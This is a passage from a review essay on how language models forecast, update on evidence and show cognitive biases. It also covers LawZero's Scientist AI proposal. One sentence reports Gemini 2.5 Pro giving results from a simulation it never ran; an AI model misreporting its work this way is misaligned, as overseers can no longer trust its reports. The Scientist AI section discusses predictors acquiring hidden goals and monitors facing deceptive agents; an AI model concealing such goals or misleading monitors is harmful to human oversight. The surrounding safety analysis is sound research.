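In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models' forecasts with ten consistency checks on questions about real events. They measured a forecaster's inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its forecasts, under a rule that penalizes contradictions near 0 and 1 more heavily. A forecaster failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its negation 60%. By this standard, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed more than half of the negation checks.

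Forecasters that were more consistent overall tended to be more accurate, but the correlation varied by check. For the conditional check, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B), inconsistency had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation check, the figures were 0.60 and −0.36. One likely reason is that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check but fails the conditional one, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

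They also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's forecasts by generating related questions and adjusting the answers until they agreed. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither their consistency on other checks nor their accuracy reliably improved. Joyce proved that some coherent alternative to incoherent forecasts is more accurate whatever happens, but the gain can be tiny. If a model gives an event 50% and its negation 60%, the adjustment changes these to about 45% and 55%, which lowers the sum of the squared errors by only 0.005. If the event's true probability was 70%, the adjustment moves the model's forecast for the event further from it.

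## Whether models update on evidence as Bayes' rule requires

A reasoner can hold coherent probabilities at every moment and still update them incorrectly when evidence arrives. It can reach a wrong posterior by starting from a wrong prior or by giving the evidence the wrong weight.

Suppose a tenth of the machines in a factory are faulty. A daily test sets off an alarm 80% of the time if a machine is faulty and 20% of the time if it is not. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by four, and a test with no alarm divides them by four.

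| Reasoner | At the start | After one alarm | After two alarms | After one alarm and one silent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Wrong prior (thinks 30% are faulty) | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Wrong update (counts every result twice) | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

After one alarm, the two mistaken reasoners give almost the same answer. Each can also give "sound" exactly the remaining probability, so no coherence check would detect either mistake. More results would distinguish them. The reasoner with the wrong prior always gives odds that are too high by the same factor, about 3.9, which enough evidence will outweigh. The reasoner who counts every result twice gets further from the correct odds with each new alarm. Stating the true base rate would correct only the first mistake.

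### Coins and proteins

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the error in language models to the prior. They gave small open models phrases such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails". Every model favoured heads. Telling a model how often the coin landed on heads helped little. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the prompt stated, and tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the coin always or never landed on heads. Putting example flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips improved the predictions considerably, although even 100 did not remove the error.

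A Bayesian's prior about a coin can take the form of α imaginary heads and β imaginary tails. Each real flip adds one to the matching count, and the probability of heads is α/(α + β). Gupta and colleagues followed the models through 100 flips, the first 50 from a coin that lands on heads 75% of the time and the rest from one that does so 25% of the time. This rule alone did not fit the predictions, so they let older flips fade:

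α ← γα + h,  β ← γβ + (1 − h)

Here h is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. The best-fitting γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across eight models. After a long run of heads, a single tail lowers the predicted probability of heads to γ, which is 88% for Llama-3.1-8B and 47% for its instruction-tuned version. A Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to having seen one head and one tail would still give heads a 96% probability after 50 heads and then a tail.

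These fits partly conflict with the paper's conclusion that the updates are mostly sound. Some discounting of older flips is reasonable when a coin's bias may change, as it did here. But with a γ of 0.47, the model in effect uses only about the last two flips, which is hard to justify when the bias changes once in a hundred flips.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested how models update from a given prior. They invented protein classes with made-up names and random properties, so that no model could know them from training. The prompt contained a prior over eight classes, the exact probability of each experimental result for each class, and the results so far. The model had to give the probability of each class. Because the prompt supplied everything needed to calculate it, any error lay in the update. In a second task, a game of twenty questions about animals,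 they compared each model's beliefs with those implied by its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal.

With reasoning off, all five open models gave probabilities far from the correct posterior after a few experiments. The models also chose which experiments to run, and they ended up giving the right answer over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian doing the same task. The newer models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability.

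On the protein task, reasoning nearly eliminated these errors for the three models that could use it, and the remaining errors were mostly arithmetic slips. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In a harder version of the task, the posterior had no exact formula and had to be simulated. Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that this needed a simulation, then reported results from one it had never run. When it could execute Python code, it wrote a real simulation and came close to the correct posterior.

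The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A network only has to keep a tally to predict the next flip, whereas the protein task requires multiplying several probabilities for each of eight hypotheses and rescaling the results. A model with reasoning off has to do this without writing out any steps. The form of the information also matters, because the protein prompts state the prior and the probabilities of results outright, and Gupta and colleagues found that models respond to examples but make poor use of stated percentages. Finally, Gupta and colleagues could pick the γ that suited each model, which makes its behaviour look more Bayesian, while Filbry and colleagues fixed everything in advance.

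A model's prior is harder to separate from its updating when the prompt does not give the probabilities of the evidence. In some of Sun and colleagues' problems, models saw past cases with up to five yes-or-no features, and the correct probability depended only on how many features were present. Strong reasoning models made errors, mostly in their stated beliefs. The errors shrank when the researchers redefined the correct answer to depend on which features were present, so the models may have been updating reasonably under a different assumption about the data.

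### Learning from a Bayesian's guesses

Developers can also train a model to update better. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the model acts as a flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated users never state their preferences. There are only 624 possible users, so the researchers could calculate exactly what an ideal Bayesian would believe after every round.

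On new sets of flights, the ideal Bayesian picked the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B scored 37% both times, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Neither asking the models to reason step by step nor extending the task to 30 rounds helped much. None of these models had the training in long reasoning that helped so much on the protein task.

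Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended the flight the ideal Bayesian would have, which was often wrong, especially in early rounds. Models trained on the Bayesian's recommendations did better, even though the test was to predict the user's actual choice.

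| Gemma 2 9B | No extra training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights, after one round | 37% | 50% | 57% |
| Flights, after five rounds | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels, after five rounds | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping, final round | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating the Bayesian's guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and revise. Noise in the correct answers probably matters as well. Suppose that among users who would make the same choices so far, flight 1 is best for half, flight 2 for 30% and flight 3 for 20%. The Bayesian recommends flight 1 every time, so its recommendations consistently reflect one rule for reading the evidence. The correct answer is flight 2 or 3 in half of the examples, for reasons the conversation doesn't reveal. A model trained on correct answers would still learn these proportions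 from unlimited examples, but with ten conversations per user, the noise makes the rule harder to learn.

The skill carried over to hotels and to a shopping simulation with real products, although the models were fine-tuned only on flights. The shopping result is more impressive because shoppers' possible preferences are too varied for anyone to specify an ideal Bayesian. For some models, the advantage over training on correct answers was smaller in shopping. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, scored 69%, against 66% when trained on correct answers. Models trained directly on shopping conversations did better than those trained on flights.

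When 500 people replaced the simulated users, the original models did well from the start but did not improve from round to round. They apparently had a good prior, since most people like cheap flights, and hardly updated it. The fine-tuned models did improve, and they beat the ideal Bayesian, which assumed that people always choose according to their stated preferences.

### Four requirements

A model could make these recommendations without internally representing anything like a Bayesian's beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B against four requirements: the model should act as an ideal Bayesian would, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs, and compute its choice from them correctly.

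| Requirement | Measure | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Agreement with the ideal Bayesian's choice | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Representing | Distance of probed beliefs from the ideal (0 is perfect) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Using | Accuracy after researchers insert a new belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Computing | Agreement when an exact formula turns the probed beliefs into a choice | 0.86 | 0.78 |

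Reordering the first four rounds made no significant difference to either model's accuracy, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model trained on the ideal Bayesian's guesses chose wrongly, it gave the Bayesian's last choice an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the model trained on correct answers.

The researchers trained probes to read beliefs about the user's preferences from the models' activations. The probes could read these beliefs starting in the middle layers, at about layer 15 of 42. A probe could also partly recover how much the last round had changed the ideal beliefs, with a correlation of 0.59 for the model trained on guesses and 0.53 for the other. The original Gemma showed no such pattern.

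A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the network's beliefs. They averaged the activations from 500 examples with a strong preference, such as one for low prices, and blended the average into a new conversation. These edits scored 0.77, which means that the recommendation usually changed or stayed the same as it should have. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The edit worked only when it covered eight layers and dozens of tokens, so the belief is not stored in one place.

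Tsvilodub and colleagues then swapped beliefs between the models. Beliefs from the model trained on guesses raised the score of the model trained on correct answers from 0.52 to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the score of the model trained on guesses from 0.77 to 0.61. They conclude that the model trained on correct answers does not use its own beliefs. The swap suggests that this conclusion is too strong, because a model that ignored beliefs altogether would not have improved when it received better ones.

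Applying the exact formula to each model's probed beliefs helps to show whether the difference between the models comes from their beliefs or from how they use them. For the model trained on guesses, the formula agreed with the ideal Bayesian only 0.02 more often than the model itself did, so the model already made nearly full use of what the probe could find. For the other model, the formula agreed 0.09 more often. About half of the 0.15 gap between the two models in the first row of the table therefore comes from the other model's worse beliefs, and half from its worse use of them. This split assumes that the probes read both models equally well.

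However, neither model clearly works by keeping a belief and revising it each round. When the researchers blocked attention so that information could pass only from one round to the next, agreement in the model trained on guesses fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When the model could only gather evidence from all the rounds at once, agreement fell to 0.68. The model seems to rely more on recomputing its belief from the whole conversation, much as Piotrowski and colleagues' one-layer transformers did.

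### Scientist AI

Other researchers have trained models towards coherence without an ideal Bayesian to imitate. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson (2023) started with language models that had been trained on synthetic text and held contradictory beliefs. Further training on text that the models generated themselves gradually made their probabilities coherent.

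The most ambitious plan is Scientist AI, a project of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025. Its core would be a Predictor that takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), sets the target as an average over all theories of the world:

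P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that models learn goals nobody intended, either by imitating people or by being rewarded for the effects of their answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they argue that a system can predict what agents will do without being an agent itself. Training would push this system, the Predictor, only towards the Bayesian posterior for a fixed body of data, and two features of the design are meant to keep it from acquiring goals.

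A program would rewrite most of the training text as a record of who wrote what, and keep the plain factual form for measurements, proofs, the output of computer code, and hypotheses. Suppose 90% of writers would repeat a health claim whether or not it was true. A language model should give a 90% chance that the next writer repeats it, but the Predictor should not change its probability that the claim is true, because the repetition is no evidence. Most claims would not be labeled true or false, so training would treat the truth of each claim as one possible explanation of why somebody made it.

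The other feature, consequence-invariance, means that nothing in training may depend on what happens after the system releases a prediction. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose and then loses on purpose. A system scored on later events could be rewarded for making its forecasts come true in this way, which is impossible if it is scored against a fixed dataset.

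A separate program would decide whether to release each answer by querying the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps will produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will and a 30% chance that releasing this estimate will lead to harm, so the program withholds the 55% figure.

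The main theorem concerns harms that would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way, over many questions or by a very large margin. It has the form

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

Randomly initialised Predictors can be grouped into bands by how far they are from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share, so the risk is at most R times C. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If C is a billion instead, the bound is 100% and gives no assurance of safety.

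The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on the claim that C and R are both small. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because coordinated errors are rare among random networks, and that R is small because nothing in training rewards harm. The argument about R is more convincing. Training does not pick at random among equally accurate networks, and if the structures that make a network good at prediction also tend to produce internal goals, C could be enormous without any reward for harm. Bengio and colleagues reply that a network with such goals would have to reveal them in its explanations or keep making a pattern of errors that training penalises. That penalty could be slight if few training examples bear on the dangerous questions. They also concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

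Even a perfect Predictor would miss a hazard that its data did not reveal, because the guarantee is relative to the posterior, not to the truth. The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions.

The public case for Scientist AI is so far theoretical. The step that rewrites the data exists only as a list of requirements, not an algorithm, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* The flight experiments are somewhat encouraging because small models learned to approximate a posterior and then did so on a task where nobody could compute one. But they learned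 from a teacher that had the exact answer for 624 possible users and still disagreed with it about one time in six, and no such teacher exists for most statements about the world.

Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that such a predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that mismatches between its model and the world could act like persistent goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that it would have the same alignment failures as agents.

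Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system gives a bank a 90% chance of failing, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast of 5% might keep it open. Either forecast could be accurate once released. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates the outcome of releasing each possible answer, which gives it a single well-defined posterior. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that the surrounding program must then choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want that program to follow written rules that outsiders can audit, but whoever writes the rules would in effect be choosing whether the bank fails.

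Demand for a predictor is also in question, because companies want agents that get things done. Bengio accepted this point in an interview with Robert Wiblin and said that a predictor could, in the short term, improve the monitors that companies place around their agents. The predictor would then have to judge the output of capable systems that may be trying to mislead it, and the 2026 safety argument leaves adversarial queries to future work.

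## Human biases in language models

Many everyday judgments, such as what share of its budget a company should spend on advertising, have no correct answer that anyone can calculate. Researchers can still test these judgments for bias by asking a question in two versions. The treatment prompt contains something that should not affect the answer, and the control prompt leaves it out. A consistent difference between the two sets of answers counts as a cognitive bias.

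Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, built 30,000 pairs of control and treatment prompts, covering 30 human biases in 200 management scenarios. One pair tests anchoring, in which an estimate moves towards a number mentioned beforehand. The model plays a marketing manager who decides how much of a budget to spend on promoting a new service on social media, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%.

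Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scores items from this benchmark as

s = k × (μ_T − μ_C) / (n − 1)

Here μ_C and μ_T are the average option numbers the model picks under the control and treatment prompts, and n is the number of options. The factor k is +1 or −1, set so that a positive score means the model shifts in the same direction as people do. If a model averages option 5 (40%) without the anchor and option 7 (60%) with it, the score is (7 − 5)/10 = 0.2.

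Suppose people would also shift by 0.2 on this item. A model that answers 40% without the anchor could then show any of four outcomes:

| Answer with the anchor | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | Bias in the human direction |
| 80% | +0.4 | Amplified |
| 40% | 0 | Absent |
| 20% | −0.2 | Reversed |

A model is still biased if an irrelevant number shifts its answer in the opposite direction from a human's, because the number changes the answer just as much. A test that counts only human-like errors would miss this bias.

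### Textbook experiments and memory

Early work found that models made human-like mistakes. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) tested the model on twelve well-known problems. GPT-3 solved six and made common human mistakes on the other six. But it had probably read some of these problems in training, and small changes to them caused serious errors. When told that every taxi in a city was blue or green, GPT-3 put the chance that a taxi in an accident was black at 20%.

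Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, tested language models on 200 new problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. The tempting answer for the rice cooker's price is $160, but the correct answer is $80. GPT-3 answered 10.5% of the problems correctly, ChatGPT 79.5% and GPT-4 97%.

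According to the paper's full title, the biases "disappeared in GPT-4", but these problems all have a definite right answer and do not test anchoring or framing. On Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, 20 models from 2024 and earlier still showed most of the 30 biases in the human direction. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and found answers consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases.

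A model may have read about a famous experiment and how people responded to it. It could reproduce their answers without sharing their bias, or give the textbook's correct answer and still make the same error elsewhere. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran textbook experiments alongside versions with invented content, and only half the time told the model which experiment it was in.

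In the classic framing problem, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but when the same certain outcome is described as 400 deaths, most choose the gamble. Bose measured this effect as the share of certain choices under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording, which is about 0.50 for people. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was 0.02 when the prompt did not name the experiment and 0.62 when it did. It was 0.79 in an invented scenario with the experiment named. The model could not have memorised that scenario, so it may have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out and answered accordingly.

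Another result looks more like recall. Bose told Llama 3.3 70B that it was in the Asch conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer, and that it should value group harmony. The model went along with the group in 46% of trials when the task used lines, as in the textbook version, but in only 4% when it used made-up symbols.

The sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent, was practically absent in gpt-oss-120B under every condition. However, the model was told explicitly that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Apart from the conformity experiment, Bose's results come from this one model, usually with a single scenario for each version.

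### Six biases and longer reasoning

Kraishan tested seven models from 2024 and 2025, made by Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, on 30 items from Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, five for each of six biases. Kraishan sampled each prompt ten times, making 12,350 calls in all.

| Bias | Mean score | Models with a score in this direction | Statistically reliable across items? |
|---|---|---|---|
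| Anchoring | +0.163 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Framing | −0.336 | 7 of 7 | Yes |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | −0.586 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Confirmation (favouring evidence for what one already believes) | −0.139 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Escalation of commitment (close to sunk cost) | −0.070 | 7 of 7 | No |
| Availability (judging by what comes to mind easily) | −0.035 | 6 of 7 | No |

Anchoring was the only bias that went in the same direction as in humans, with an average shift of about a sixth of the scale. Four other biases went in the opposite direction in every model.

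Five items per bias are enough to detect a large effect that is similar on every item, but too few to show that a variable effect is general. The average effect must be at least about 1.24 times the standard deviation between items to pass the usual 5% test, even before correcting for testing several biases. Loss aversion has the largest average effect but fails the test because the size of the effect varies too much between items. Testing more models would not solve this, since they would all answer the same five items.

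The reversals also conflict with Malberg and colleagues' results on the same benchmark, where the average scores for framing and loss aversion were clearly positive. Newer models, the choice of items or the scoring could explain the difference. Malberg and colleagues multiply k by the control answer minus the treatment answer, while Kraishan's formula reverses the subtraction. Kraishan reports applying k so that positive scores mean a shift in the human direction, but if the benchmark's k went into the new formula unchanged, human-like shifts would appear as reversals in every model. Someone should check the released data before relying on the reversals.

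Even a genuine reversal is not necessarily a mistake. Kraishan points out that an agent that maximised expected value would score negative on the loss-aversion items. This defence does not apply to framing, where a shift in either direction means that the wording changed the choice.

Kraishan mainly asked whether longer reasoning reduces bias, and found no reliable reduction. Scores for reasoning models were on average 0.031 further from zero than those for comparable models without reasoning, a difference that could easily be chance. No model's scores moved reliably towards zero as it wrote more reasoning.

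The models did not reason for long, however. Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 and GPT-5.1 about 118. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 wrote roughly 1,300 to 1,600 whatever the limit. Reasoning helped on Filbry and colleagues' protein task, where models could calculate the answer. Models can't calculate the answer to a budget decision, so they can reason at length without finding grounds to discard the anchor.

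### When following an anchor is reasonable

Results for anchoring have varied since the early models. *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found no anchoring effect in GPT-3. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that anchors changed the output probabilities of six open models, mostly towards the anchor but by very different amounts.

Some of this movement may be sensible, because a number in a question often carries information. If a mechanic asks whether a customer is willing to spend more than $5,000 on a repair, the customer can infer that it will probably cost thousands. Similarly, a manager who is asked about spending more than 87% might infer that a high figure is normal.

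Bose measured anchoring in gpt-oss-120B with an index that is 0 when the anchor has no effect and 1 when the estimate moves as far as the anchor does. People average about 0.49. The model's index was exactly 0 for quantities it had learned and about 0.95 for invented ones. Bose acknowledges that using the anchor may have been rational for the invented quantities, because the model had no other information about them.

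Jhang separated the two explanations by telling models that the same number came either from a random-number generator or from a reliable source. The anchors were the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5, and the index was

[ln(high estimate) − ln(low estimate)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

where the high estimate is the one given after the high anchor. For a true value of 600, the anchors are 900 and 400, and estimates of 700 and 500 give an index of 0.41. A rational judge should score 0 when the numbers are random. When they come from a reliable source, the right score depends on how much the judge already knows.

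Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95 with random anchors, a result that no reasonable reading of the prompt can justify. gpt-oss-120B scored 0.04, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also scored low. GPT-6.1 Sol's low score is weak evidence of resistance to anchoring, because a pilot suggested that the model could already recall many of the true values.

The best test of anchoring would use random anchors on questions where the model has some idea of the answer but is unsure. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which confidently wrong models could resist anchors, while models with low confidence followed anchors even when their own answers were accurate. An unsure model has good reason to give more weight to an informative number, but no reason to give any to a random one.

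### Agents that search for evidence

An agent that searches for information chooses what to read, so a bias can affect the evidence it collects as well as the answer it gives. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models on questions about 1,000 small fictional worlds. They recorded each agent's queries, the documents the search returned, the documents the agent opened, and its final answer.

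| Model | Anchoring: more wrong answers | Sunk cost: less switching | Wrong hint: lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

All figures are in percentage points, and the −2.0 figures are too small to distinguish from no effect.

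**Anchoring.** Here the anchor was the first search result, not a number. The first page always showed one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Nine of the ten models were more likely to give the wrong answer when the document supporting it came first. The result for the tenth, Claude Fable 5, was uncertain because many responses were missing.

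In a passive version, the models could not search, and the prompt contained the full text of all the relevant documents. Order then had no detectable effect on any model except Qwen3-Next. But the versions differed in how much evidence a model could see as well as in its role, because an agent that searched could make only three tool calls. In one of the worlds, three documents support the right answer and two support the wrong one. A model given all five can count how many support each answer, but an agent that searches once and opens two may find one for each answer and have little except order to help it choose.

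This explanation partly fits Claude Opus 5. When the wrong document came first, the model never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the right document, but it gave the wrong answer in 43% of the other trials. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer 66% of the time even after opening the right document. GLM-5 showed a small effect partly because it declined to choose in 89% of trials.

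Xiao and Yu tested agents for sunk cost bias by giving each one a record of either ten unproductive search steps or an equally long series of neutral searches, then checking whether it switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 87% of trials after the neutral record and 23.5% after the unproductive one. Seven of the other eight models with usable results showed smaller drops.

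The apparent contradiction with Bose's finding may arise because Bose's prompts stated that the project had poor prospects, while these agents had to recognise a dead end for themselves. Whether the record described the work as the agent's own or someone else's also made no detectable difference. In people, responsibility for the earlier decision is one explanation of the sunk-cost effect. The agents may instead have continued a pattern in the prompt, as models do when they learn in context.

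**Confirmation bias.** In some trials, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. This hardly affected Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, but lowered the accuracy of both GPT-5.6 models by over 40 points. Their searches returned evidence against the suggestion much less often. This is partly mechanical, because a keyword search that includes the suggested name finds documents that mention it. Qwen3-Next mostly failed to open the opposing evidence, while GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 often opened it and still answered wrongly. The drop in accuracy may also reflect trust in the user who made the suggestion.

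### Biased users

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) found that users did not pass on their particular biases to a model during a conversation. For example, a user who showed anchoring did not make a model especially prone to anchoring. The paper tested eight older models, including GPT-4o, with no earlier message from a user, a neutral message or a biased one. A neutral message increased measured bias in seven of the eight models. In most models, bias was slightly lower after a biased message than after a neutral one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average size of the bias was 0.35 with no message, 0.44 after a neutral one and 0.40 after a biased one.

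These figures ignore the direction of each shift, so they mix bias with random variation. On Malberg and colleagues' benchmark, which uses the same basic score, a program that picks options at random averages about 0 when the score includes direction and 0.54 when it ignores it. Some of the increase after a user's message may therefore come from less stable answers rather than more bias.

### Which remedies work

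No single prompt reduces every bias. Kraishan asked models to restate all the numbers in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but the average drop was only 0.015, less than a tenth of the effect, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. With random anchors, this lowered the anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34 for Qwen3-8B but raised it from 0.04 to 0.20 for gpt-oss-120B.

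Instructions to look for opposing evidence had mixed effects too. When Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis, accuracy after a wrong hint rose by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing documents but became 10.5 points less accurate. It often gave the wrong answer even after reading the right evidence, so finding more of that evidence did not address its main weakness.

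*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debiasing prompts on three older models. The prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list, but made judgment biases such as anchoring and sunk cost slightly worse. It also steered the activations of two open models away from directions associated with bias, which cut the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. This did little harm to other abilities in Llama-3.3-70B, but in Qwen2.5-72B, steering against judgment biases lowered scores on other tests by up to 19 points.

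## Biases without a human counterpart

Benchmarks such as the one by Malberg and colleagues start from a list of human biases, so they can find only errors that people also make, or reversals of those errors. A language model may also have biases that no psychologist has described.

A bias counts as new here if people lack it, or if they have it so weakly that the human explanation cannot account for it in models. Sensitivity to the order of options is a borderline case. Survey respondents often favour early options in a written list and late ones in a list read aloud. The usual explanations are that people tire of reading and forget what they heard first. Neither would explain why a model's choice between two short options, both in its prompt, depends on which comes first, so the effect probably has a different cause in models.

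### Predicting errors from the training objective

An animal's way of life is a clue to its abilities. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely less on stored food. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models in *Embers of Autoregression*, asking what errors a system would make if it were trained mainly to predict the next word of internet text.

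Their prediction comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how likely the output is as a piece of text, whatever the input. This should not matter when only one output fits the input. In the rot-13 cipher, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, so every coded message has exactly one solution. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will give some probability to near misses, and its choice between the candidates can then depend on how likely each one is as text.

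Suppose the correct decoding of a sentence ends "a bridge of their owl". The model's knowledge of the cipher favours "owl" over "own" by 100 to 1, but ordinary text favours "own" in that position by 1,000 to 1. The combined odds are 10 to 1 for "own", the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' errors should look as if the models did this calculation, not that they actually do it.

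To test this, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a less likely set by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, and a very unlikely set by shuffling the words of those sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones. The wrong answers are even better evidence, because when the researchers changed one word of a likely sentence, as in the "owl" example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the expected word more often than the correct one.

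| GPT-4's task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (shuffled sentence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (ordinary sentence) | 53% (shuffled sentence) |
| Count letters | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical order) | 32% (reverse alphabetical order) |
| Apply a formula | 33% (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 0% (similar formula with no common use) |

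The counting figures are from Ku and colleagues, who suggest that 30 is easier because it appears more often in text. The last two rows compare common and rare tasks. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%), which makes it less likely that reversing an order is simply harder.

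GPT-4 also gave no warning of these errors. McCoy and colleagues asked it to rate, from 1 to 10, the difficulty of 15 questions it had just answered wrongly, and it rated every one a 1. A later version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found similar effects in more models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0.

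The researchers did not test people, so they could not establish that the effect is absent in humans. They suspect that people have a weaker form of it. Readers often take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, and someone decoding by hand might well write "own" for "owl". But the researchers expect people can mostly ignore how likely a sentence sounds when a rule determines the answer. If so, the effect meets the second condition for a new bias.

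### Later models

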